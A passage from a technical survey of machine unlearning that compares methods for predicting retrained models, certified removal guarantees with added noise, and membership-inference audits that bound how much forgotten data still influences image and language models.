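MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for each measured output, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Retraining once takes less computation than a single pass and gives every output. MAGIC saves computation only when predicting how the same output would respond to many different forget sets, because after the backward pass each new prediction is just a sum. This may apply to a company with thousands of separate deletion requests, but not to an auditor with one forget set.

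Chen and colleagues reduce the number of passes by relying on the linearity of differentiation, which lets one pass measure any weighted combination of outputs. Measuring the average loss on 500 test images therefore takes one pass, the same as measuring the loss on one image, but opposite changes cancel in the average. They offer two methods for recovering the individual influences from a few combinations. MAGE chooses the combinations that best reconstruct the whole table of influences, and SPELL chooses those that best preserve the ranking of removal effects for each output. Both add a forward pass to every backward pass.

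The table shows how these savings affect accuracy for 500 outputs. With a correlation of ρ, even a perfectly scaled prediction has an error of about √(1 − ρ²) times the typical variation between subsets. This estimate treats the rank correlation as an ordinary correlation, which is reasonable for bell-shaped data.

| Method and setting | Backward passes | Removed | Rank correlation | Error left, as a share of typical variation |
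|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, fine-tuned language model | 500 | 1% | 0.995 | 10% |
| MAGIC, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 1% | 0.91 | 42% |
| MAGIC, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 5% | 0.78 | 63% |
| SPELL, fine-tuned language model | 100 | 1% | 0.55 | 84% |
| SPELL, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 1% | 0.45 | 89% |
| SPELL, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1% | 0.34 | 94% |

SPELL beat the other low-compute methods at these budgets, but cutting compute tenfold on CIFAR-10 lost most of the accuracy. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, MAGE reconstructed the table of influences with a relative error of only 0.16, but its correlation with retraining was 0.34. Outputs with large influences dominate the reconstruction error, so the error can be low even when predictions for most outputs are poor.

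### Datamodels and Datamodel Matching

A datamodel learns the effect of training data from examples. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, trained 20,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the data, and recorded their outputs. For each input x, they then fitted a linear formula with a coefficient βᵢ(x) for every training record, so that adding up the coefficients of the records in a training set (plus a constant) approximates the output of a model trained on it. To predict the retrained reference's output, they start from the existing model's output and subtract the coefficients of the forget set:

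predicted output on x = current output on x − Σ βᵢ(x)

They use these predictions to solve the problem of when to stop in methods that raise the loss on the forget set. The right stopping point for each record is its loss under the retrained reference. That loss varies between records, so some overshoot it while others have yet to reach it.

The Datamodel Matching method predicts what a retrained model would output on the forget set and on a sample of the retain set, then trains the existing model until its outputs match those predictions. To see how well this could work with perfect predictions, the researchers first used the outputs of models they had actually retrained. Matching these outputs took less than 5% of the computation of full retraining, while training from scratch on the retain set took more than 60% to get equally close to them on the forget set.

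They measured closeness with a score called KLoM, short for KL divergence of margins. A margin expresses how strongly a classifier favours the right class over the others. For each photograph, they collected the margins from 100 retrained models and 100 updated ones and sorted both collections into 20 bins. If P(b) and Q(b) are the shares of retrained and updated models in bin b, the score is

KLoM = Σ P(b) · log(P(b) / Q(b))

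A score of 0 means the two histograms are identical. Giving empty bins a share of 0.00001 avoids division by zero and caps the score at about 12. Because the score compares two distributions, it allows for run-to-run variation, but it can only be used to evaluate an unlearning procedure over many runs, not the single model that a developer releases.

On CIFAR-10 and a 17-class subset of ImageNet, Datamodel Matching came close to full retraining and clearly beat earlier gradient-based methods, which often scored worse overall than leaving the model unchanged. But some retained photographs still had noticeably different margins, perhaps because the matching undid some of the original overfitting. The updated models also differed from the retrained ones in being 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate on all nine CIFAR-10 forget sets, though that difference would be welcome in a product.

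The 5% figure excludes the computation needed to build the datamodels. Training 20,000 models on half the data takes roughly as much computation as 10,000 full retrainings. Georgiev and colleagues found that 1,000 models were enough for effective unlearning, which reduces this to about 500 retrainings. If each later request saves 95% of a retraining, the developer needs more than 500 requests to recover the initial computation. But they tested only single requests, and they caution that the datamodels may need recalibration after many updates. Replacing the fitted coefficients with estimates from TRAK, an approximation related to influence functions, cut the computation needed to estimate them a thousandfold. The resulting model matched a retrained one less closely, but still more closely than earlier methods did.

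### Altering the training data along influence directions

A developer who can predict a change may still need a way to produce it. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues, 2026) studies an indirect route called Deep Perturbation Learning. The developer slightly alters training images so that brief further training on them should shift the weights the way an influence function predicts the removal would.

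The forget set was a random 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, and each comparison used a model retrained with the same random seed. The method failed as a direct means of removal in all three runs. In the most closely studied run, the retrained model classified 94.6% of the forgotten photographs correctly, while the best altered-data model classified all of them correctly. The altered-data model's average gap from the retrained model, across accuracy and membership statistics, was 4.4, compared with 1.7 for Saliency Unlearning, which adjusts the weights most associated with the forget set.

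They also tried the altered images in two supporting roles. When another method did the removal and the altered images only helped preserve accuracy, one run in three met the criteria. No run met the criteria when the images were the starting point for a method based on adversarial examples.

The researchers found that the public code didn't do what the mathematics described. It computed each direction on a randomly cropped, flipped and rescaled image, then applied it to the original, where the pixels no longer lined up. Its changes to the labels were so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded them away. Even after they corrected the image directions, the solver for the inverse Hessian was far from converging, with 98.5% of its starting error remaining after 20 iterations and 98.0% after 80. The results are therefore evidence against the directions this code computes, and an accurately computed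 influence direction might do better. A developer's assurance that an update follows the influence function is weak evidence until someone checks what the code computed.

### Using a prediction as a check

Suppose an auditor predicts one output of the retrained reference and knows from earlier retraining that such predictions are off by at most e. The updated model's output should then lie within e of the prediction. A tighter tolerance could reject a perfect removal.

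Let d be the size of the change that retraining would cause, and let e be the prediction error. A model that nobody has updated is a distance d from the right answer, so it may be as close as d − e to the prediction. The auditor can be sure of rejecting it only if d − e is larger than e, so the effect of the removal must be more than twice the prediction error. Run-to-run variation adds to that error.

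An example with invented numbers shows what happens otherwise. The original model has a loss of 0.20 on a photograph it is meant to forget, and retraining without the photograph would raise the loss to 0.26. The predictor, which is accurate to within 0.10, estimates the retrained model's loss at 0.18, so the auditor accepts any loss between 0.08 and 0.28. The retrained model passes, but so does the original, whose loss is even closer to the prediction. If the photograph had been mislabelled and retraining would have raised its loss to 3.00, the original model would fail by a wide margin despite the same prediction error.

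As a rough guide, an error above 50% of the typical variation is too large for this kind of check. Every SPELL result in the table exceeds that threshold, as does full MAGIC on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data removed. Many certified unlearning methods face a similar constraint because they estimate the retrained model and then add noise to hide the error. Rubinstein and Hopkins note that the noise must scale with the best available bound on the error, so a predictor that is accurate in tests doesn't help until someone proves a bound on its error.

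Averaging over many records makes small effects easier to detect. If the errors on 100 records are independent and typically 0.10, the error of their average is about 0.01, small enough to detect an average change of 0.06. But averaging doesn't remove errors that tend to be in the same direction, and adding up the estimated influence of each record often underestimates the effect of removing a group.

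The comparison should also cover more than the loss. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) removed a class of handwritten digits with several gradient-based methods, matching each method's loss on the forget set to the retrained model's. The output probabilities still differed substantially from the retrained model's. The loss depends only on the probability of the right answer, so checking it alone doesn't show how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers.

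### Random subsets and chosen forget sets

All the correlations reported for MAGIC, MAGE and SPELL come from random removals. A random 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 mostly unrelated photographs, and nearly all of them still have similar ones in the retain set. The records in a real forget set, however, are often related to each other.

Zhao and colleagues derive formulas that help explain why this matters. For linear regression with n records, they define the forget self-leverage, a matrix K with a row and a column for each forgotten record. An entry on the diagonal measures how distinctive a record is, given the retained data, and the other entries measure how much pairs of forgotten records overlap. Their formulas imply that a first-order influence estimate recovers only the fraction

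1 / (1 + λ)

of the true change when the forgotten records' prediction errors lie along an eigenvector of K/n with eigenvalue λ. The shrinking fractions in the five-number example are a special case.

Suppose 20 forgotten records each have a diagonal entry of 0.05 in K/n. If they are unrelated, λ is 0.05 and the estimate recovers 95% of the change. If they are nearly identical and have the same label, their overlaps add up, so λ is about 1 and the estimate recovers half. Someone who tested the predictor only on unrelated records would therefore expect a 5% error on the nearly identical ones, where the error is actually 50%.

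Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, makes the same criticism of methods that add up separate influences, and notes that extra computation cannot reduce the resulting error. Gunn's alternative also estimates the higher-order terms, which describe how records interact. When both records are removed in the two-step example, the second-order term corrects the prediction from 1 to 0. The scheme stores random summaries of these terms during training, so nobody has to choose the outputs or the forget set in advance.

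Gunn proves that the error can be made as small as desired for a small forget set if the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition called stability. The computation and storage required grow with the inverse square of the error. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.1 takes about 100 times the computation of ordinary training and the storage of about 100 models. The experiments support stability only for microgpt, a very small language model, so it is still unknown whether it holds for large models.

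Datamodels provide some direct evidence that an attribution method can get better at predicting random subsets without getting better at predicting a chosen forget set. Georgiev and colleagues replaced the full datamodel with memorization scores, which measure only each record's effect on the model's output for that same record. The results were as good for random forget sets but clearly worse for groups of similar photographs. As they increased the number of models used to fit the datamodels from 1,000 to 40,000, predictions for random subsets kept improving, but the KLoM scores on actual forget sets levelled off.

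The full datamodels predicted the effect of removing similar photographs well, even though the researchers had fitted them to random halves of the data. This is encouraging, but the researchers used the datamodel coefficients to find the six groups of similar CIFAR-10 photographs, so the datamodels had already captured the shared influence of each group. Two of the ImageNet forget sets avoid this problem because each contains 200 photographs from a single original class.

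### Making and checking an update with the same predictor

A datamodel, like an influence estimate, can't check an update that the developer made with it. In the illustrative example, a developer who trains the model to the predicted loss of 0.18 will satisfy an auditor who uses the same datamodel, even though a retrained model's loss is 0.26. Georgiev and colleagues avoided this problem in their evaluation by comparing the updated models with models they had retrained.

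A second predictor helps only if its errors differ from the first's. MAGIC, TRAK and linear datamodels all add up the effects of separate records, so all three could underestimate the effect of removing the same group of related records. Comparing their predictions with retrained models would reveal the mistake even if the three agreed with each other.

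## What does a removal certificate guarantee?

An auditor who has measured a predictor's error on past removals still can't be sure of its error on a new forget set. Certified unlearning replaces the measured error with a proved limit. The developer updates the model, proves how far the result can lie from a reference that never used the forget set, and adds enough random noise to hide the remaining difference. The certificate is a pair of numbers, ε and δ, that limits how well anyone could tell the two apart. (This ε is unrelated to the extra weight in the influence function derivation.)

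### From ε to an observer's confidence

The update and the reference procedure can both involve random choices, so each gives a range of possible models. Let S be any set of models that an observer might look for, such as all models with a low loss on one photograph. An update is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every S,

Pr[updated model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[reference model in S] + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. The inequality comes from differential privacy, a guarantee that the output of a procedure barely depends on any one record.

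Suppose first that δ is 0, so no observation of the model can be more than e^ε times as likely under one history as under the other. By Bayes' rule, examining the model can multiply an observer's odds in favor of either history by at most e^ε. If ε = 1 and the odds start even, they rise to at most 2.72 to 1, which is 73% confidence.

*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) treats the certificate as a limit on how well the observer can use a statistical test to tell whether a model came from the update or from the reference procedure. The last column of the table shows the largest share of updated models that the observer could detect while mistaking 5% of reference models for updated ones.

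| ε | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Highest confidence, starting from 10% | Highest detection rate with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.2% | 13.6% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.3% | 99.4% |

An ε of 5 therefore allows almost perfect detection. But these are upper limits, and an actual observer may do much worse. Auditors can find lower limits by attacking the model.

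The number δ allows for rare failures of any severity. Suppose an update matches retraining perfectly except that once in 100,000 runs it leaves the original model unchanged. The update still satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001.

The inequality compares probabilities over many possible runs, so it describes a procedure. One set of weights can't show whether it holds, just as one throw of a die can't show whether the die is fair. A developer might run a certified procedure 20 times and release the most accurate result. A single run could have produced the same weights, but the single-run certificate doesn't cover them because the developer chose from 20 draws of the noise.

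Unlike behavioural tests, a valid certificate with a small ε also covers tests nobody has thought of. The same limit applies to anything an observer does to the weights, including further training. A model that only suppresses the forgotten material would fail, because someone could extract that material and tell the model from the reference. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to bound how much forgotten material small changes to a certified model's weights can bring back.

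### Hiding the error of a Newton step

In 2020, Guo and colleagues introduced certified removal for linear models such as logistic regression. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) describes the method as adding a random linear term to the training loss and later removing a record with one Newton step.

The random term is b · θ, where θ stands for the weights and b for a vector of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. When a record has to go, the developer takes a Newton step on the loss of the retained records. For a mean, as in the five-number example, that step lands exactly on the retrained answer. For logistic regression it misses slightly, so the gradient at the new weights is a small vector g instead of zero:

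∇R(θ) + b = g

where R is the loss on the retain set. Moving g to the left gives ∇R(θ) + (b − g) = 0. The updated weights are therefore exactly the ones that retraining would have found if the random vector had been b − g. An observer who knows all the retained records can work out that vector, but then has to judge whether it is an ordinary draw or a slightly shifted one. If g is short compared with σ, the observer can hardly tell.

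A standard rule for Gaussian noise gives the amount needed to hide a shift of a given length:

σ = (length of the shift / ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

With δ = 0.00001, the square root is 4.84. A leftover gradient of length 0.01 then needs σ of about 0.048 for ε = 1 and about 0.48 for ε = 0.1.

The argument depends on convexity. A strictly convex loss has only one point with zero gradient, so weights with zero gradient must be the retrained weights. A deep network's loss has many such points, and some of them may depend heavily on the removed record. A small gradient therefore doesn't show that a deep network is close to one trained without the record.

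The argument also relies on known constants. The developer chooses σ during the original training, before anyone asks for a deletion, so the limit on g has to hold for every record that might be deleted. That limit depends on how large one record's gradient can be, how fast the curvature can change, and how low it can fall. In a linear model, a penalty on large weights guarantees a minimum curvature. After several deletions, the leftover gradients may add up to more than the noise can hide, and the developer then has to retrain.

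### Which model is the reference?

Guo and colleagues compare the updated model with one retrained by the same randomised procedure. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, object that this procedure adds noise to every trained model, even if nobody requests a deletion. They train without noise and add it only after the Newton step. They compare the result with a model trained on the retain set and passed through the same unlearning procedure with an empty deletion request, so that model receives noise too.

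They prove that the Newton step lands within

2 · M · L² · m² / (λ³ · n²)

of the retrained weights when m of n records go. Here L limits the size of one record's gradient, M limits how fast the Hessian changes, and λ is the minimum curvature. Suppose L and M are 1, λ is 0.1, and 10 of 10,000 records go. The limit is 0.002, so ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 require noise of about 0.01 on each weight. In a model with 1,000 weights, the noise vector has a length of about 0.3. If the developer can prove only that λ is at least 0.01, the required noise is 1,000 times greater, because the formula contains the cube of λ.

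The two definitions support different claims. Suppose a procedure discards the model and outputs random weights. Under Sekhari and colleagues' definition, it receives a perfect certificate, with ε and δ both 0, because it also replaces the reference with random weights. The procedure has removed the forget set's influence, but its output does not resemble an ordinary retrained model. Under Guo and colleagues' definition, the same procedure fails unless retraining also produces random weights. An auditor who sees a certificate under Sekhari and colleagues' definition therefore needs separate evidence of the model's accuracy.

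Sekhari and colleagues therefore also count how many records a developer can delete while keeping the expected test loss within 0.01 of the best possible. For n records and d weights, their method handles about n/d^(1/4) deletions, while methods that rely on differential privacy alone handle about n/d^(1/2). With 10,000 weights, and ignoring constants, their method can delete a tenth of the data and the others a hundredth. Their method stores the Hessian instead of the training records, so it is practical only for small models.

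A certificate's guarantee also depends on what the observer can see. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2021) distinguishes between certifying everything the algorithm keeps and certifying only what it publishes. The weaker, output-only condition allows more efficient deletion, but a company could meet it while keeping a noiseless copy of the weights, and the guarantee would not apply to anyone who obtained that copy. For convex models, the paper's algorithms can process an unlimited sequence of deletions without the error or the running time per deletion growing.

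For deep networks, a long sequence of deletion requests can also undermine the guarantee. Gupta, Jung and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* that most earlier guarantees for non-convex models hold only if people choose their deletions independently of the published models. Someone who asks for removal because a model revealed something embarrassing breaks that condition.

### Certificates for deep networks

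Zhang, Dong and colleagues extended certified Newton updates to deep networks in 2024. According to Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, the method needs a smooth loss, which rules out common activation functions with a sharp corner. It also needs a unique optimal model and the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at that model, which is the curvature in the flattest direction. These last two requirements are hard to meet because deep networks usually have many minima and many nearly flat directions.

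*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) returns to weights saved earlier in training, which depend less on the forgotten record, and repeats only the rest of training without that record. The method allows a non-convex loss, but Koloskova and colleagues note that it assumes that the loss is smooth and that the model is trained by gradient descent with noise added to the result. The noise grows exponentially with the smoothness constant, which limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights move, because in a non-convex loss two nearly identical models can move further apart at every step. If each step can widen the gap by 1%, then 1,000 steps can widen it about 21,000-fold, and the noise has to be large enough to cover that worst case.

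Koloskova and colleagues avoid unknown constants by setting their own limits on the weights and gradients. They first clip the trained weights, shrinking the whole vector to a chosen length C₀ if it is longer. They then fine-tune on the retain set, and at each step they clip the gradient to a maximum length C₁, shrink the weights by a fixed fraction, and add Gaussian noise. Clipping keeps any two starting models within 2C₀ of each other and limits how much further one step of size γ can separate them to 2γC₁. The repeated noise makes the two models harder to tell apart until the certificate holds. The proof does not require the loss to be convex or smooth. After fewer than 100 noisy steps, the researchers switch to ordinary fine-tuning, which needs no noise because it uses no forgotten records.

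They tested the method with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, removing a random 10% of the data from small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also tested it on ResNet-18, a larger image network already trained on public photographs, freezing most of the network and training a new three-layer head. The table gives the number of epochs (passes through the training data) needed to reach a target accuracy.

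| Model | Accuracy | Certified method | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, whole network of 20,000 weights | 30% | 4 epochs | 6 epochs |
| CIFAR-10, whole network of 20,000 weights | 50% | 23 epochs | 30 epochs |
| CIFAR-10, new head on ResNet-18 | 85% | 9 epochs | 10 epochs |
| CIFAR-100, new head on ResNet-18 | 60% | 32 epochs | 34 epochs |

The savings shrink as the target accuracy rises, and with the pretrained network they are only 6% to 10%.

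If the certificate is valid, almost none of the saving can come from what the original network had learned. The proof relies on the clipping limits and doesn't assume that the two starting models are similar, so the guarantee also holds when one is trained and the other is untrained. Suppose 99% of runs from the trained network reach 40% accuracy by the tenth epoch. With ε = 1, the chance of missing that target from untrained weights is at most 2.72 × 1% plus 0.001%, so at least 97% of those runs would also reach it by the tenth epoch with the same noisy steps.

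Koloskova and colleagues interpret the network's quick recovery as a sign that some earlier training survived, but the settings of the run they plot make this unlikely. Each noisy step halves the existing weights, so after 30 steps less than a billionth of their original size remains, and noise has replaced them. The network may instead recover quickly because the noisy steps produce a better starting point than the usual random weights. Applying the same steps to an untrained network would test this explanation.

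To keep what a model learned from the retained records, any method has to prove that the forgotten records changed the model only a little. Sekhari and colleagues can prove this because their formula uses the curvature and the other constants. Koloskova and colleagues do without those constants, so they have to hide the entire starting model.

Training with differential privacy from the start would give a certificate without any later update. But a guarantee of ε for one record weakens to kε for k records, so an ε of 0.1 per record becomes 5 for an author with 50 records. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, a model trained this way never exceeded 20% accuracy within 50 epochs, even with an ε of 50.

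### Less noise for simpler models

Recent work has reduced the computation needed for certificates, mainly for linear models. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (Doikov and Koloskova, 2026) uses repeated Newton steps on the retain set, then adds noise in proportion to the remaining error. With ε close to 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise scale is about ten times the upper bound on that error. Each tenfold reduction in noise takes roughly the same small number of extra Newton steps. Gradient descent may need many more because its step count also depends on the scale of the data.

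The number of Newton steps depends mostly on the share of data removed, the strength of the penalty on large weights, and how badly the original model predicts the forgotten records, so removing ordinary records takes little computation. The noise is smaller in directions that the retained records determine well. The theorems cover models such as logistic regression and assume that the original training reached the exact minimum.

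The number of steps needed also depends on how the certificate is defined. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) covers models with about as many weights as records. For a fixed number of deletions, the error in a model with p weights shrinks as 1/p^0.5 after one Newton step and as 1/p^1.5 after two. Ignoring constants, the error with 10,000 weights is 0.01 after one step and 0.000001 after two. Pandey and colleagues report that, under this earlier analysis, removing even one record takes at least two steps. They prove that one step is enough if the certificate compares the observer's task with telling apart two Gaussian distributions. The earlier definition suits Gaussian noise poorly and requires far more of it. Their result holds only if the number of deletions grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of records, which is 10 for 10,000 records.

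Benarroch and colleagues reduce the noise by fitting it to the record being removed. Most methods use enough noise to hide the most influential record possible. Theirs adds up how far the chosen record could have moved the weights at each training step, counting early steps less if later training shrinks their effect, and makes the noise proportional to this total. When training involves no randomness, the developer can compute the total exactly by storing one running number per record.

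The researchers tested the noisy-training version on a model that estimates depth in photographs of rooms. A frozen network turned the photographs into 38,400 patches, and they trained a single linear layer of 1,537 weights on top. Removing a patch took 80 steps, compared with 800 for the original training. With ε = 1, the noise for a typical patch was one-eleventh of the level needed to cover every patch, and for 98.9% of patches it was at most half that level.

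Accuracy improved greatly, but the model was still poor when the guarantee was strict. With ε = 0.1, the typical depth error was 0.8 to 3.0 metres for most of the patches examined, compared with 4.5 metres when the noise had to cover the worst case. The method also reveals new information, because a record that needs unusually heavy noise was probably unusual itself. The main certificate doesn't cover this, and the researchers calculate separately how much is revealed.

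### Gaps between the proof and the released model

The assumptions behind a certificate often fail in practice. Newton-based certificates assume that training reached the minimum, but developers usually stop earlier. Benarroch and colleagues applied the method of Guo and colleagues to their depth model after 1,000 training steps and got an ε of about 4,000. Guo's method became competitive only after about 5,000 steps. Benarroch's own method gave an ε between roughly 1 and 10 throughout, but it doesn't cover deep networks. It requires a convex loss, and with noisy training it covers only linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

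Convexity alone doesn't guarantee useful limits either. Two usual assumptions are that the curvature of each record's loss is at least a fixed minimum in every direction and never exceeds a fixed maximum. Pandey and colleagues show that these assumptions conflict when a model has about as many weights as records. In a penalised linear regression on n records, keeping the maximum fixed leaves each record with a guaranteed minimum curvature proportional to 1/n. If a non-quadratic loss has the same minimum, the limit that Sekhari and colleagues prove grows in proportion to n, so a larger dataset would need more noise.

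Some certificates require constants that nobody can compute for a large network. One is the smoothness constant, a limit on how fast the gradient can change anywhere. Measuring the rate of change at a million points shows only that the constant is at least as large as the highest value found. An estimate that is too low invalidates the certificate, while one set very high to be safe can require enough noise to ruin the model. Clipping removes the need for this constant, but Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that noise still becomes more harmful as models grow. A model with a billion weights has 50,000 times as many as their CIFAR-10 network, so with the same noise on each weight, the noise vector would be about 220 times longer.

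The more accurate results cover only the last layers of a model, trained on top of frozen layers. Koloskova and colleagues argue that their certificate covers the whole model, because the frozen layers were trained on public data and never change. This is correct as long as the forget set wasn't used to train the frozen layers. If the public data included someone's photograph, removing its influence from the last layers doesn't remove its influence from the frozen ones. Training only the last layers also takes little compute, so a certified method saves less by avoiding retraining.

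A correct certificate can still have an ε too large to be useful. An ε of 10 allows an observer who starts with even odds to reach 99.995% confidence. An ε of 4,000 rules out nothing that a test could detect. A value that large gives an auditor no reason to believe that the removal succeeded, but it doesn't show that the removal failed either, since the proof may be very loose.

The code may also differ from the proof. For the run that Koloskova and colleagues plot, the formula in their main theorem would require noise of about 4.1 on each weight at ε = 1, but the run used 0.25. They say they calculate the noise in practice with a tighter, more complicated formula, so the difference isn't necessarily an error, but an auditor would have to repeat that calculation to confirm the certificate. Code can also contain ordinary mistakes, like those Wu and colleagues found in the public code for Deep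 Perturbation Learning.

Even when the code is correct, the certificate is valid only if the developer runs the code as specified, which means giving it the right forget set, drawing fresh noise, keeping the noise secret, and releasing the first result. Someone who knows the noise added to the final weights can subtract it and recover the weights from before it was added. An outsider who has only the released weights and the certificate can't tell whether the developer followed these steps, and so has to trust the developer's account of the run.

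## What do audits of approximate unlearning find?

Most approximate unlearning methods come with no certificate of removal. Auditors can still test them by trying to tell updated models from models that never used the forget set, and counting how often they succeed. Success shows that some influence of the forget set remains. Failure is good evidence of removal only if the test was sensitive, and many published tests were not very sensitive.

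### One rule for every record

The usual membership test applies the same rule to the whole forget set. Suppose that set holds an easy photograph and a hard one. Models that never trained on them have a loss of about 0.1 on the easy photograph and 2.0 on the hard one, varying by about 0.1 between runs. After an update, the losses are 0.5 and 1.6. The average is 1.05 in both cases, so an auditor who compares only averages misses that each photograph's loss is about 0.4 away from its usual value, well outside the variation between runs.

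In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) built a per-record test called U-LiRA and measured how much the usual tests miss. To test one record, they train many models with it and run the unlearning method on each, then train many others without the record. They convert p, the probability each model assigns to the record's correct answer, to the score log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out probabilities close to 0 or 1. They fit one bell curve to the scores of the unlearned models and another to the scores of the models that never saw the record. The test then computes which curve makes the score of the model under audit more likely.

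For example, suppose the scores of unlearned models are normally distributed around 2 and those of models never trained on the record around 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 2 is then 7.4 times as likely for an unlearned model. If both histories were equally likely beforehand, the probability that a model with this score once trained on the record is 88%.

The researchers trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. They ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per classifier, each with 200 photographs from a single class. They used half of the resulting 10,240 models to build the test and half to try it out. Before any unlearning, both U-LiRA and the best ordinary test were right more than 78% of the time. After the two strongest unlearning methods, the ordinary test was right less than 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. U-LiRA's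 advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. Both tests ranked the methods in a similar order, so the ordinary test, which takes less compute, may help developers choose between methods, though they can't use it to show that the chosen method works.

Hayes and colleagues also fine-tuned Google's language model PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 invented ones, then tried to remove the invented ones. For the invented private facts and false answers, U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80%. Random strings were hardest to identify after two epochs of unlearning, but by the tenth they were as easy to identify as before. The update had overshot, so the model now assigned them a lower probability than text it had not been trained on.

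Stopping unlearning separately for each record didn't solve this. The researchers dropped each random string from the update once its probability had fallen to the average for models that never saw it. The probabilities of many dropped strings kept falling, apparently because unlearning the others lowered the probability the model gave to random strings in general. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

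A per-record test can also be wrong about a single model. The researchers trained 100 models on data that included one particular photograph, then made each model unlearn it, varying only the order of the data. U-LiRA classified ten of the models as never having trained on the photograph.

### Side effects on other records

Unlearning can make the remaining training records easier to identify. Hayes and colleagues tested a method that raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, and found that U-LiRA identified nearly 70% of the retained photographs more confidently than before unlearning. Starting from a model trained with differential privacy doesn't reliably prevent such problems. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (Gu, He and Chen, 2025) found that most approximate methods did not adequately protect both the removed and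 the retained records.

But greater exposure of retained records isn't evidence that a removal failed, because retraining from scratch can cause it too. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) ran a standard membership attack before and after full retraining. On CIFAR-10, the share of retained photographs that the attack recognised as training data rose from 80% to 91%. On three other image datasets, it rose by 7 to 11 percentage points. These figures don't include false alarms, so the attack may have labelled more photographs as training data whether or not they were.

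The same researchers built an attack that compares the original model's predictions with the updated model's. On one image dataset, it classified records as forgotten, retained or unseen with 95.6% accuracy, even though the unlearning method was sharded training, which removes records exactly. Comparing the two models can therefore reveal which records were deleted whether or not any of their influence remains. An auditor looking for remaining influence should test the updated model without using the original's outputs.

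Such a visible difference might serve as evidence for someone whose data a company claims to have deleted. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) proposes using it that way, but finds that none of eleven existing methods produced a clear difference while also forgetting well, preserving the model's abilities and keeping leakage low.

### From correct guesses to a bound on ε

U-LiRA measures how often its guesses are right, and that rate is hard to compare with a certificate. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) converts correct guesses into a lower bound on ε. Koloskova and Koyejo also helped develop one of the methods tested, certified clipping (Koloskova et al.).

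The auditor sets aside a pool of training records, divides it into batches, and picks half of the batches at random. They train a model on the retain set plus the chosen batches, then use the unlearning method to remove those batches. The reference is a model trained on the retain set alone, so it is the same whichever batches they picked. After a perfect removal, no one could tell from the updated model which batches had been chosen.

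A second step tests this. The auditor guesses, using only the updated model's outputs, that some batches were in the training data and that an equal number were not, and may abstain on the rest. Random guessing gets half of these right on average. The auditor repeats the whole procedure with a new random choice each time and averages the number of correct guesses.

Six batches make the conversion to ε easy to follow. There are 20 ways to choose three of them, so a random guess at the full selection is right 5% of the time. If the certificate holds with δ = 0, the updated models from any two selections each lie within ε of the same reference, and so within 2ε of each other. Bayes' rule then limits the chance of naming the right selection to

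e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19)

For ε = 1 this is 28%. If an auditor named the right selection in 60% of a very large number of runs, that would show that ε is at least about 1.7. With fewer runs, the proven bound is lower, because the calculation allows for lucky guesses and keeps the chance of a false accusation at 5%. The full version also gives credit for partly correct selections.

### Results on photographs and on Shakespeare

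Sarmasarkar and colleagues applied the audit to a small network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. For the methods without a valid certificate, they treated each of the 4,500 photographs in the pool as its own batch, and the auditor made 3,000 guesses per run. They used 50 runs to fit bell curves for each photograph and another 10 to test the guesses.

They also audited a small text model trained on the lines of 300 Shakespeare roles. They cut the lines of 33 roles into 400 pieces to form the pool, and the auditor made 100 guesses per run. The table gives the lower bounds on ε, with a range where the bound varied with the method's settings.

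| Method | CIFAR-100, random forget set | CIFAR-100, forget set from mostly separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based update with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Alternating ascent and descent | 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 | 0.17 to 14.42 |
| Certified clipping | about 0 | about 0 | not tested |

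ε describes the forget set as a whole, so a value of 80 does not mean that every photograph is fully exposed. By the formula, a bound of about 80 means that roughly 66% of the 3,000 guesses were right, and 142.5 means about 71%. Each guess is only moderately reliable, but getting that many right by luck is so improbable that the updated models must still depend on which photographs they were once trained on.

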